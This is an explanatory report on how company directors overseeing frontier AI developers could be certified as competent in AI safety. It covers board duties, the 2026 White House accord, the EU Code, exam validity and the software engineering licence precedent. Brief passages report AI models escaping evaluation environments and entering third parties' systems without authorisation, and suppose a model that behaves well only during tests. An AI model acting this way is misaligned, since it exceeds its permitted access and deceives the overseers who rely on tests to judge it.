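# Defining and certifying AI safety competence for company directors

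## What are directors of AI companies being asked to oversee?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, that trains AI models that are the most capable of their time, or close to it. Many researchers and some of these companies' leaders think such models pose catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large or irreversible harm, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control over AI systems. In September 2026, six AI companies promised that members of their boards of directors would oversee the controls on their most capable models. To do that well, a director needs AI safety competence, which is the knowledge and judgment to tell whether a developer understands its severe risks and controls them adequately. No recognised credential shows that a person has this competence.

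### Boards, committees and the reports they read

A board of directors sits at the top of a company and is usually elected by the shareholders. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and is accountable for whether the company follows the law. It leaves the running of the company to managers, who work there full time, direct staff, and decide from day to day what to build and when to release it.

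Some directors are also managers, often including the chief executive. The rest are non-executive directors, whom Americans usually call outside directors. They hold no management job, often have careers elsewhere, and may meet only a few times a year. An independent director is a non-executive who also has no business, family or financial tie to the company that could sway a decision. Because a full board has little time for any one subject, it delegates some subjects to committees of a few directors each. There is typically a committee for the accounts and another for executive pay, and sometimes one for risk. Each committee studies the details, questions the managers concerned and reports back to the board.

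So directors mostly base their decisions on written reports. Staff, rather than the non-executives on a safety committee, test the models, read the training code and watch the logs. Other staff summarise the results, and the committee receives a summary of those summaries before its meeting. At each step someone chooses what to leave out, and that person often works for the managers whose plans the committee is supposed to check.

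Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or outside experts. An outside expert must have been chosen with reasonable care, and the directors must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence. Delaware's courts also expect a board to have some way of learning about serious dangers. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report on food safety. In such cases, courts ask only whether directors made a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and respond to its warnings, not how well they understood the reports.

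### The White House accord

The American commitment to board oversight of AI dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which some reports call by its other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The accord covers the frontier models that the companies train and deploy today, although "superintelligence" ordinarily means AI far beyond human ability. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

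Each company agreed to build four layers of controls and audits. The bottom layer consists of internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team above them has the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls.

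The board is responsible for the fourth layer. Each company must designate an independent committee of its directors, which oversees and receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. The committee must also ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. A strength of this design is that the committee can compare the teams' reports with the auditors'. But its duty to ensure fixes covers only problems that someone has identified, so a danger that no team or auditor looked for would not come before the committee unless a member asked about it.

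The accord is two pages long, and one page holds the signatures. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) carries nearly all of its wording, as reported by the news agency ANI. The only condition that wording places on the committee is that it be independent. It doesn't define independence, require members to have training, experience or knowledge of AI, or expressly give the committee power to stop a training run or block a release. These gaps are weak evidence of intent, because a single page of principles leaves most things out and the companies also agreed to meet regularly to draw up standards and best practices. For now, though, a company could fill the committee with people who have never read a safety evaluation and still keep its word.

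Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

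The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, where SpaceX is now the company listed for Elon Musk's AI business. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should "aim to hold" a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

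The board's commitment is the weakest of the five, since a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has arguably still complied. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A committee could therefore meet at the end of January to review compliance with standards only days old, with an auditor a month into the job and no audit report. At the first meetings, directors will probably rely heavily on what managers choose to present.

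### The European code

European rules reach boards differently, through the EU's AI Act, which places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risk", roughly harm on a very large scale. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives those companies a way to show they meet these duties. A company may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did that month, but the Act still applies to it.

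Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It uses the phrase "management body" because some European companies have a single board, while others, as in Germany, have a supervisory board separate from the executives. The Code distinguishes the management body in its supervisory function, which corresponds to the non-executive directors on an American board, from the same body in its executive function.

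Under the commitment, a company assigns four responsibilities. Executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research or of product, own and manage the risks. At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. Internal auditors, and outside ones where appropriate, provide assurance that the work is adequate. The company's supervisory body is responsible for overseeing all of this. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have done enough on oversight if it gives the job to a specific committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. A smaller company may give it to a single member of the supervisory body.

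Here the Code closely resembles the White House accord, but it adds two duties. The management body must see that the people responsible for risk have adequate resources, including staff, money, access to information and computing power. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions about risk and raise concerns without retaliation. Directors cannot judge whether resources are adequate without some view of how dangerous the models are, since that determines, for example, whether a safety team of fifty is large enough. Yet Commitment 8 sets no test of knowledge for those who oversee risk, although the Code sets requirements for outside evaluators.

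### What the work takes

The task implies roughly six abilities that a committee member should have, though neither document lists them. The abilities overlap, and a person may be strong in one and weak in another.

Safety committees will often receive the results of model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. To interpret a pass, directors need to know how the test was run. Suppose that testers try forty times to get a model's help with a step in making a chemical weapon, and the model fails every time. Even if those trials were independent and typical of real use, the true success rate could be around 7%, because a model with that rate would still fail all forty trials about one time in twenty (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a determined user can try more than forty times. The testers may also have made only plain requests, whereas a skilled person would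 have reworded them or given the model extra tools. Directors don't need to do the arithmetic themselves, but they should know to ask how many attempts there were, who made them and with what help.

Developers then put evaluation results into a risk report, a written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous their models are and why their safeguards suffice. Directors need to be able to find the assumption that the argument relies on most with the least evidence. For example, a developer may reason that testing a model's hacking skills is safe because the test environment has no route to outside systems. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into third parties' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.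 The developer's argument could be careful at every other step and still fail, because all of it depends on the test environment being isolated.

Directors must also weigh rare and severe outcomes, for which experience is a poor guide. Suppose a disaster that would kill a million people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. The expected toll is ten thousand deaths a year, yet there is about a 90% chance that ten years would pass without the disaster. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, that figure would be about 99%. A decade without a disaster therefore does little to distinguish the two risks, even though one is ten times the other. Experienced business people sensibly judge ordinary risks by past record, but directors who judge rare disasters the same way will misjudge them.

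No director can master every subject involved, so directors need to know which expert to ask about what. A director who asks a weapons biologist about network security, or an auditor about biology, may get an unreliable answer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. Neither background, Desai argues, qualifies a person to assess a whole AI system. Desai also describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a wider endorsement. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may do this work, but the warning still holds.

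Security claims are easy for directors to accept. A developer's most sensitive asset is a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes it work. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer can truthfully say "We have found no evidence of a breach" after barely looking for one. A better claim specifies which attackers the defences are meant to stop, since defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service or the company's own employee. It also includes what happened when skilled people tried to break in.

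The last ability is to refuse or delay a release under commercial pressure. Managers can estimate how much revenue a late release would lose and how many customers would go to a competitor, but the harm that the delay might prevent has no date and may never happen. A director must be able to hold out anyway, and also to recognize when a delay is pointless because the extra time would settle nothing. This ability is partly a matter of nerve, so it is debatable whether it counts as competence.

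It also depends on two qualities that people often confuse with competence. One is independence, the only quality the accord requires. A retired bank chairman with no ties to the industry may be independent but have no idea what an evaluation report has left out, while a developer's former head of research may understand every page but hold shares that lose value if the release is delayed. The other is commitment to a mission. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A director may sincerely believe in that purpose, but the belief doesn't help them spot a bad argument and can make them too quick to trust colleagues who share it. A board needs all three qualities, and each has to be checked differently. For example, a search of financial ties can reveal a conflict of interest but not whether a director can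 follow a risk report.

### Certificates, certifications, licences and accreditation

If companies or regulators wanted proof of competence, they would have to choose among several kinds of credential with confusingly similar names. A certificate records that someone completed a course, with or without a test at the end. Certification means that a body has found that a person meets a published standard. The holder usually has to renew it, and the body can withdraw it. A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do the work. Accreditation is recognition that an organisation is fit to certify, audit or assess others.

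American medicine has examples of the first three. A doctor who attends a weekend course on ultrasound receives a certificate. The American Board of Internal Medicine certifies doctors who pass its examinations in internal medicine. Neither allows a doctor to treat patients, which requires a licence from a state medical board. Britain has a clearer example of accreditation. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service examines organisations that certify others and decides whether they are fit to do so.

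Only the weakest of these exists for AI safety competence. Many AI courses give certificates to directors, but as of December 2026 no recognised body certifies that a person can judge whether a frontier developer has its severe risks under control, and no government licenses anyone to do so. A licence would need a law, and neither the White House accord nor Commitment 8 of the European Code creates one. Certification would need a published standard for this competence, and there is none that the field accepts. Without such a standard, an accreditor has no basis for assessing a certifying body.

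Some related schemes exist, but their names are easy to misunderstand. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and a company called AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects data, with AIUC-1, a certification that involves technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Both parts examine a company or its products, not its directors.

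## How would anyone know that a qualification measures the right thing?

A professional body that wrote a standard for AI safety competence and examined directors against it would still have to show that a pass meant something. Testing specialists call this validity, and Shepard (2016) quotes the definition on which the main American associations agree: the degree to which evidence and theory support the way people interpret and use a test's scores. Validity therefore depends on how a test is used. An exam on machine learning vocabulary might be a valid way to admit students to a course but a useless way to choose who oversees a weapons evaluation. A company that used an existing exam for a new purpose would have to justify that use, with new evidence if necessary, as the California State Personnel Board notes in a summary for public employers.

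The definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes jointly with two other American bodies, one for psychologists and one for specialists in educational measurement. The 2014 edition is free to read in the three bodies' *Open Access Files*. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the committee they named to revise it.

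A second document, ISO/IEC 17024, sets rules for bodies that certify people. ISO (2026) published its third edition in March 2026, and accredited certifiers have 36 months to switch to it, according to IAS (2026), an accreditation body. The new edition defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. Its draft, ISO (2025), defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what the certification scheme intends it to measure. This is narrower than the American definition. If a scheme equated AI safety competence with knowing the names of the main evaluation methods, a good quiz on those names would count as valid. The main safeguard against such a scheme is the requirement to study the job first.

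### From the job to the questions

That study is called a job analysis or practice analysis. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes the usual method, in which experts list an occupation's tasks and practitioners then report in a survey how important each task is or how often they do it. Under the draft ISO rules, the certifier must also work out what competence each task requires and check the exam's content against the results.

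The job of AI safety director is very new. The committees promised in the White House accord need only aim to meet by the end of January 2027. Early members could describe what they do, but it may not be good practice. If most committees mainly listen to managers' presentations, a survey of members will record that as the core of the job. Asking how often members do each task would also mislead, because a committee might block a release only once in five years, and that might be the most important thing it does in that time.

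Margolis and colleagues warn that lists of separate tasks tend to leave out the thinking behind the tasks. They describe an alternative that starts from the problems practitioners must solve and the settings where those problems arise. For a safety committee, one such problem might be that the company's own testers and the external auditor disagree about a model nine days before its release.

The next step is a blueprint, which fixes how much of the exam goes to each subject. It could be a grid, with the abilities a director needs down one side and the occasions for using them (a routine review, a release decision, an incident) along the top. Survey answers inform the weighting, but someone still has to decide whether interpreting evaluation results deserves 30% of the marks or 15%.

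Experts then write the questions. Multiple-choice questions can cover many topics in an hour and are easy to score, but candidates choose from a list, whereas a director reading a risk report has to notice unprompted that something is missing. American bar exams have for years included a task in which candidates produce a piece of legal work from a small set of documents. A certifier could set a similar task using a risk report. Greater realism doesn't guarantee validity, though. Margolis and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice question with a recording attached may be as good as an elaborate simulated examination at testing whether a medical student can interpret heart sounds.

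Certifiers must also decide what candidates may consult. Margolis and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which physicians answered timed questions with or without an electronic reference work. Access to the reference did not change what the test measured, although with unlimited time the test might have measured skill at looking things up. An AI assistant is a harder case because it could write much of a candidate's answer. Directors will use such assistants in their work, so banning them would make the exam less like the job, but unrestricted use could mean that the exam measures the assistant's competence instead of the candidate's.

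### Setting the pass mark

No calculation can show how much knowledge is enough, so most certifiers have a panel of experts decide, usually with some version of the Angoff method. The panel first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate. *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (Assessment Strategies Inc., 2014) defines this candidate as someone with the minimum knowledge and skill to perform acceptably. Each judge then estimates, for each question, what share of borderline candidates would answer correctly. Here is an invented example with three judges and four questions.

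| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do forty failed attempts to misuse a model show? | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Which assumption in this risk report has the least evidence? | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| Which expert should the committee ask about a stolen password? | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| What is missing from "We have found no evidence of a breach"? | 80% | 75% | 55% |
| Expected score out of 4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

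Each judge's column adds up to the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate. As Ricker explains, the pass mark is the average of those totals. Here it is 2.6 out of 4, so a candidate needs three correct answers to pass.

On a hundred questions with the same pattern, the judges' totals would be 75, 65 and 55, and the pass mark would be 65. The standard deviation of those totals is 10. Ricker treats this as the standard error of the pass mark, but the usual formula divides it by the square root of the number of judges, which gives about 6. Another panel of three could easily have set the pass mark at 59 or 71.

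More judges would help, but a new scheme would struggle to find them. Babcock writes in *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams* that the American Board of Radiology's panel consists of doctors who already hold the certification. The first panel for AI safety directors would have no certified directors to draw on, and its members would have to imagine a borderline candidate without ever having met one. Margolis and colleagues recommend that judges answer some of the questions under exam conditions, and that programmes with the resources repeat the standard setting with a fresh panel. The field is so small that a second panel might use up many of the people who would otherwise be candidates.

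### Consistency and renewal

Reliability is the consistency of results across different sittings, versions of an exam and examiners. For a credential, consistency matters most in the pass or fail decision. If the pass mark is 65%, a candidate who would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly would still fail an exam of 100 randomly drawn questions about 12% of the time, and an exam of 25 about a third of the time. Long case exercises are especially prone to this error because there is only time for a few, and examiners who apply the marking scheme differently add further error.

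Certifiers normally estimate consistency from the results of many candidates. Margolis and colleagues concede that neither old nor new methods work well for small programmes, some of which test fewer than fifty people a year. A sensible stopgap is to check that the exam has enough separate questions on each important subject, but this can't show how often candidates would get a different result if they took the exam again.

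Competence can also go out of date. Under the draft ISO rules, a certifier must justify how often holders renew, taking account of the maturity of the field, changes in technology and the risks an incompetent person would pose. All three favour a short interval for AI. The holder's own declaration of continued competence is not enough. Margolis and colleagues suggest repeating the job analysis about every seven to ten years, which would be far too slow for this job. Some American medical boards now send doctors a few questions every month or two, and a certifier could adapt that practice to ask directors about a new kind of failure soon after a developer disclosed it.

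### Evidence that a pass means something

All of these steps produce evidence from content, which shows that the questions match the job. Mehrens argues in *Assessing the Quality of Teacher Assessment Tests* that such evidence suits licensing exams best, because they are meant to establish the minimum competence that prevents harm to clients. National Academies' *Testing Teacher Candidates* (2001) records a similar view among other specialists, some of whom thought it impossible to get any other kind. But Shepard describes how reforms that began in the 1970s rejected the idea that each type of test needs only its own type of evidence. Rejecting that idea seems right for directors, because a person can correctly answer every question on an exam that experts consider relevant, yet stay silent when a chief executive is impatient to launch.

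A certifier can also compare exam scores with other measures. If AI safety competence is real and the exam captures it, scores should rise with scores on another good test of the same ability, and experienced evaluators should score higher than directors with no relevant background. Agreement between two tests is weak support by itself, since both may reward fluent use of jargon. It is equally useful to check whether scores closely follow abilities the exam isn't meant to measure. If they followed general reading ability almost perfectly, the exam would add little to a reading test.

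The most persuasive evidence would be that people who passed later did the job well and people who failed did it badly. Margolis and colleagues call this the gold standard and say that it is impossible to obtain for licences, because those who fail never practise. Voluntary certification allows a comparison between certified and uncertified people, and medical researchers have made many such comparisons. A voluntary certificate for AI safety directors would in principle allow the same comparison, provided that some uncertified people also joined the committees.

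### The missing record of performance

In practice, there would be too few directors for a useful comparison. If each of the six companies in the accord put five directors on its committee, there would be thirty. Suppose, generously, that researchers tested forty, later obtained a trustworthy measure of how well each performed, and found a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and performance, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

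The standard way to find the uncertainty in a correlation of 0.3 from 40 directors is to convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, which gives ½ ln(1.3/0.7) ≈ 0.31. The standard error on that scale is 1/√(40 − 3) ≈ 0.164. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.013 to 0.632, which converts back to a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.56 for the correlation. The result would be compatible with both a useless test and a very good one. Narrowing the interval to between 0.2 and 0.4 would take about 320 directors.

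Nobody has a trustworthy measure of directors' performance. The outcome that matters most is whether a catastrophe happens, but a decade without one does little to distinguish good directors from poor ones, or a large risk from a small one. If each of six companies had a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, and excellent committees would halve it, the chance that no company had one over ten years would be about 55% with ordinary committees and 74% with excellent ones, so a decade without a catastrophe would be the more likely result in both cases.

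Boards also decide together, so the formal record may not show what each director contributed. If a committee of five votes unanimously to delay a release, one member may have found the flaw and the other four followed, but the record may show only the vote. The ISO definition ties competence to intended results, yet even a well-documented individual decision can't be judged by its result. The most important intended result in this job is preventing disasters, and if a director insists on a delay that prevents one, nobody may ever find out. A director who approves a reckless release may also be lucky.

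### Substitutes for results

Alternatively, certifiers could have experts rate decisions instead of outcomes. Several experts would receive the papers a director had at the time, with names and later events removed, and each would separately rate what the director asked and decided. Hiding the outcome matters because people tend to think better of a decision that turned out well. Certifiers could measure how closely the raters agreed, but raters who share a school of thought may agree and all be wrong. Margolis and colleagues report a relevant objection from the measurement theorist Michael Kane that validating a test against a second measure means the second measure must be validated too.

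Examiners could also plant errors in documents. An examiner might take a sound risk report and delete the number of attempts behind one result, swap in a test of an older model, and describe a network as isolated when a diagram on another page shows a connection to the internet. Candidates would gain marks for each flaw they found, but they must also lose marks for false alarms, because otherwise someone who objected to every paragraph would get full marks. For the same reason, some of the documents should contain no flaws. With this method, the examiner knows the right answers without waiting for a disaster. But examiners can plant only errors they have thought of, and the most dangerous gap in a real report may be one that nobody in the field has recognised.

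Either measure would lose value once people trained for it. If the flaw in three exams in a row were a missing number of attempts, preparation courses would teach candidates to look for it, and scores would rise without candidates getting better at spotting unfamiliar flaws. Margolis and colleagues see no inherent problem in courses that teach the underlying skill, only in those that teach tactics for passing. Certifiers could invent new kinds of flaw for every sitting, but that is expensive with so few fees to cover it, and candidates in a small field are likely to know one another. A certifier that sold its own preparation course would have a financial reason not to check closely whether the course taught only tactics for passing. The draft ISO rules treat training and certification within one organisation as a threat to impartiality, which the certifier must remove or minimise.

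### Passing the wrong people and failing the right ones

Even a fairly accurate test can mislead when few candidates are competent. Suppose that 100 people apply, 20 of them are competent, and the test is right 80% of the time for competent and incompetent candidates alike. It passes 16 of the 20 competent candidates and wrongly passes 16 of the other 80, so half of the people who pass are not competent. If 50 of the 100 applicants were competent instead, 50 people would still pass, and 40 of them would be competent.

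Retakes make the problem worse. If everyone who failed could try once more, with the same chance of passing as before and no extra learning, about 48 people would pass in total, and 60% of them would not be competent.

The certifier could raise the pass mark. The same test might then pass 10 of the competent candidates and 4 of the others. Compared with the original mark, that prevents 12 wrong passes but adds 6 wrong failures. The change is worthwhile unless wrongly failing a competent person does more than twice as much harm as wrongly passing an incompetent one.

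In most professions, as Margolis and colleagues observe, wrongly failing a candidate harms the candidate, while wrongly passing one harms society. With AI safety directors, much of the harm from either error would fall on society. An incompetent director with a certificate may reassure colleagues who would otherwise have asked their own questions. If the test rejects an able person, the seat may go to someone worse, and the loss is greater if the rejected person was the only one on the committee who could read an evaluation.

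Adding a second test of a different kind would work better than raising the pass mark, if the two tests' errors were independent. If each test were right 80% of the time, requiring candidates to pass both would let through about 13 of the 20 competent candidates and only 3 of the other 80. Two written exams by the same authors would probably give wrong results for the same candidates, so the second test would need to catch different mistakes, for example by having assessors watch how candidates question a manager who is keen to release a model.

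## Can a field without settled methods certify anyone?

An AI safety exam for company directors would need experts who agree on the right answers. Many researchers say that their field has not reached that point and call it preparadigmatic, meaning that its practitioners do not yet share basic theories, methods and standards of success. If they are right, a certifier may have little to test directors on.

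### Kuhn and the preparadigmatic argument

The word "paradigm", as applied to sciences, comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he thought that a science in its normal periods develops because its members adhere to a paradigm, which gives them puzzles, tools for solving them and a way to recognise a solution. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools argue about fundamentals. Kuhn's examples include optics, where no single view of the nature of light won general acceptance before the end of the seventeenth century. An examiner in 1600 could have tested whether candidates knew what the followers of Aristotle and Epicurus believed about light, but could not have marked answers about what light is without favouring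 one school.

In *Pre-paradigmatic*, Dovetail applies the term to agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them) and to AI alignment more generally (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Dovetail reasons that researchers broadly agree on which problems need solving but have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* calls AI safety as a whole pre-paradigmatic, using the American Psychological Association's definition of a pre-paradigmatic science as one that lacks consensus about what its subject is and how to approach it.

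Directors oversee much more than alignment research, so the label may fit their work less well. Kuhn was also writing about sciences that explain nature, whereas a safety committee judges whether a company has its product under control. People can sometimes make that kind of judgment without a settled theory. Engineers built and improved steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. Inspectors in that period could still learn to spot a faulty safety valve, but they had frequent boiler explosions to learn from.

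### What is settled enough to examine

Computer security is probably the most mature part of a safety committee's work, and security professionals have taken exams in it for decades. Most of them would agree that a company should protect its model weights from an ordinary criminal by letting few people copy the file, logging every access, and hiring outsiders to try to break in. They would disagree much more about how to stop a foreign intelligence service.

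Incident response also has established steps. NIST, the American standards agency, first published a guide to handling computer security incidents in 2004, and an exam could fairly test candidates on what a committee should find out on the first day of a breach. It is less clear how investigators should handle an incident caused by an AI model, for instance how far they can trust the model's own account of its actions.

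Some of the knowledge behind model evaluations is statistics. For example, how much evaluators can infer from forty failed attempts does not depend on a theory of AI. Evaluators also know that a test means little if its questions were in the model's training data. But they have not agreed on how hard testers must try before concluding that a model lacks an ability, or on how well behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use.

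A certifier could therefore write a defensible exam today on ordinary cases in all three subjects. It could also ask candidates to describe the open problems, since Dovetail says researchers largely agree on what those are. But a director's hardest decisions will often involve unsettled cases, where the board would be relying on the director's judgment.

### When experience produces good judgment

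In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuitive judgment deserves trust when two conditions are met. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment.

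Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. In "wicked" environments, feedback teaches the wrong lesson. The paper's example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. Because the doctor didn't wash between patients, the examination spread the disease and made the predictions come true.

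Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas directors usually have days to read a report, calculate and consult. Their conditions for reliable intuition still apply to directors, because directors need intuition to notice when a page of a report looks odd, and because people who never learn when they were wrong find it hard to improve even their careful reasoning.

Of the six abilities a committee member needs, interpreting evaluation results comes closest to meeting both conditions. The same signs recur in weak tests, such as few attempts or unskilled testers, and feedback can arrive within days if another team tries harder and gets a different result. A director could learn a lot from studying thirty such pairs of results. But those lessons may not hold for a new generation of models, and a model that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would keep producing reassuring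 results.

Directors can practise finding the weakest assumption in a risk report by using sample reports with planted errors, where they learn immediately whether they were right. In real work, they learn that an assumption was wrong only when it visibly fails, as happened when models reached the internet from test environments.

Kahneman and Klein note that auditors who are expert with hard data, such as what customers owe, may do much less well with soft data, such as signs of fraud. Similarly, some security claims are easier to check than others. A company can hire a team of attackers and learn within weeks whether its defences stop that team, but it gets no feedback when a spy copies a file unnoticed.

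Directors can learn fairly easily which expert to ask, because people's specialities change slowly and some advice can be checked against later events. It would be easier still if experts always recognised the limits of their skill. Kahneman and Klein suggest that weather forecasters and engineers tend to, because they have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Alignment researchers have less of all three and may be more willing to answer questions outside their expertise.

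People who judge the risk of rare disasters have neither reliable cues nor much feedback to learn from. Each year without a disaster can feel like proof of good judgment, so people who were only lucky can develop what Kahneman and Klein call an illusion of skill. Statistical formulas do better than people in some fields with weak cues, such as consumer lending. But a formula has to be fitted to many similar cases with a measurable outcome, and there is no such record of AI catastrophes.

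Resisting commercial pressure may be even harder to learn from experience, because a delay visibly loses sales, while most risky releases cause no obvious harm. Directors could grow more confident every year in a harmful habit of approving them.

Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill within one profession "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. A single pass covering all six abilities would hide this unevenness. A certifier could more honestly award separate passes for interpreting evaluations and questioning security claims, and make no claim about a candidate's judgment of rare disasters. A board can't assess that judgment by how confident a candidate sounds, since people without the skill can feel just as confident as those who have it.

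### The software engineering licence

Software engineers had a similar argument about their field's maturity in the late 1990s. According to a 1998 CFCSEIC newsletter, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers had decided that software engineering had enough knowledge behind it to support licensing. The Board recognised the discipline that June. *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999) describes the rules from the viewpoint of the Board's former executive director. No exam existed, so applicants needed a suitable degree, 16 years of experience (12 with an accredited engineering degree) and references from at least nine people, five of them licensed engineers. Engineers who worked only on their own employer's products were exempt.

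Texas asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, part of a large engineers' association, to help define criteria for an exam. The two professional societies had worked together since 1993 to establish software engineering as a profession. The ACM set up an advisory panel in March 1999, and in May its governing council declared that it opposed licensing as premature (ACM, 2002).

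The Texas Board told the panel that it wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. Communications of the ACM's *Not Now, Not Like This* recounts that the panel agreed no test could do that, because software had no equivalent of building codes. Most members feared that if the ACM helped, people would wrongly believe the profession knew how to keep them safe. A minority thought licensing was coming anyway and that the ACM should improve it. Some hoped that starting to license people would help the field mature.

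At first the ACM planned to keep working with the IEEE Computer Society on a written body of knowledge, but in June 2000 it left their joint committee because its council thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. The ACM said that a licence would imply an assurance of reliable software, and that knowledge and practice were too immature to support such an assurance.

*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, explains why an ACM task force they chaired on safety-critical software objected to licensing. Experts had not agreed on a comprehensive body of knowledge for such software. Examiners typically updated licensing exams every three years, too slowly for computing, and most states' licences lasted for life. After legal challenges from candidates who lost marks on subjectively graded questions, the examiners had switched entirely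 to multiple choice, which the task force thought could not test skill in this work. Almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software would also be exempt from licensing. Knight and Leveson added that most of these objections applied to voluntary certification too.

The IEEE Computer Society instead continued the guide to the body of knowledge and developed its own certification. In 2008 it joined the Texas Board and two other engineering organisations in proposing a national exam to NCEES, the council that writes licensing exams for American engineers. NCEES approved the project after ten state boards sent letters of support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. Texas stopped licensing software engineers in 2009 to wait for the exam.

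*A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) describes how a licensing exam for software engineers was designed. The designers followed the method that testing specialists recommend, starting with a survey of practitioners. They sent it to 4,386 working email addresses and received 323 completed replies, a rate of 7.36%. On average, respondents would have given safety, security and privacy just under 10% of the exam, but a committee of experts raised the share to 14%. The final design was an eight-hour, open-book exam with 80 multiple-choice questions. Laplante and colleagues expected ten states to require licences from 2013 and the others to follow eventually, but said nobody knew how many people would take the exam.

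Very few people took the exam. According to the NCEES notice ending it, five sittings since 2013 had 81 candidates in total, or about 16 each. For April 2018, 19 people registered. NCEES must review any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and its board voted in February 2018 to drop this one after the April 2019 sitting.

IEEE-USA InSight attributes part of the shortage to a general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, because many good software engineers had the wrong background for it. The exemption for company employees probably mattered too. Software engineers in Britain could become chartered without such an exam, but the consultant Trevor Burridge wrote in a sidebar to Speed's article that few applied because employers did not ask for chartered status, and employers did not ask for it because few people had it.

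The exam ended for lack of demand, which doesn't prove that the ACM was right about the field's immaturity. An exam can have a proper job survey and expert weighting and still fail because nobody needs the result. A directors' exam would also have too few candidates. Six committees of five directors would supply only thirty, which would trigger a review under the NCEES rule. It would need other candidates, such as managers and auditors, or a sponsor willing to run it at a loss.

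### Certifying early or waiting

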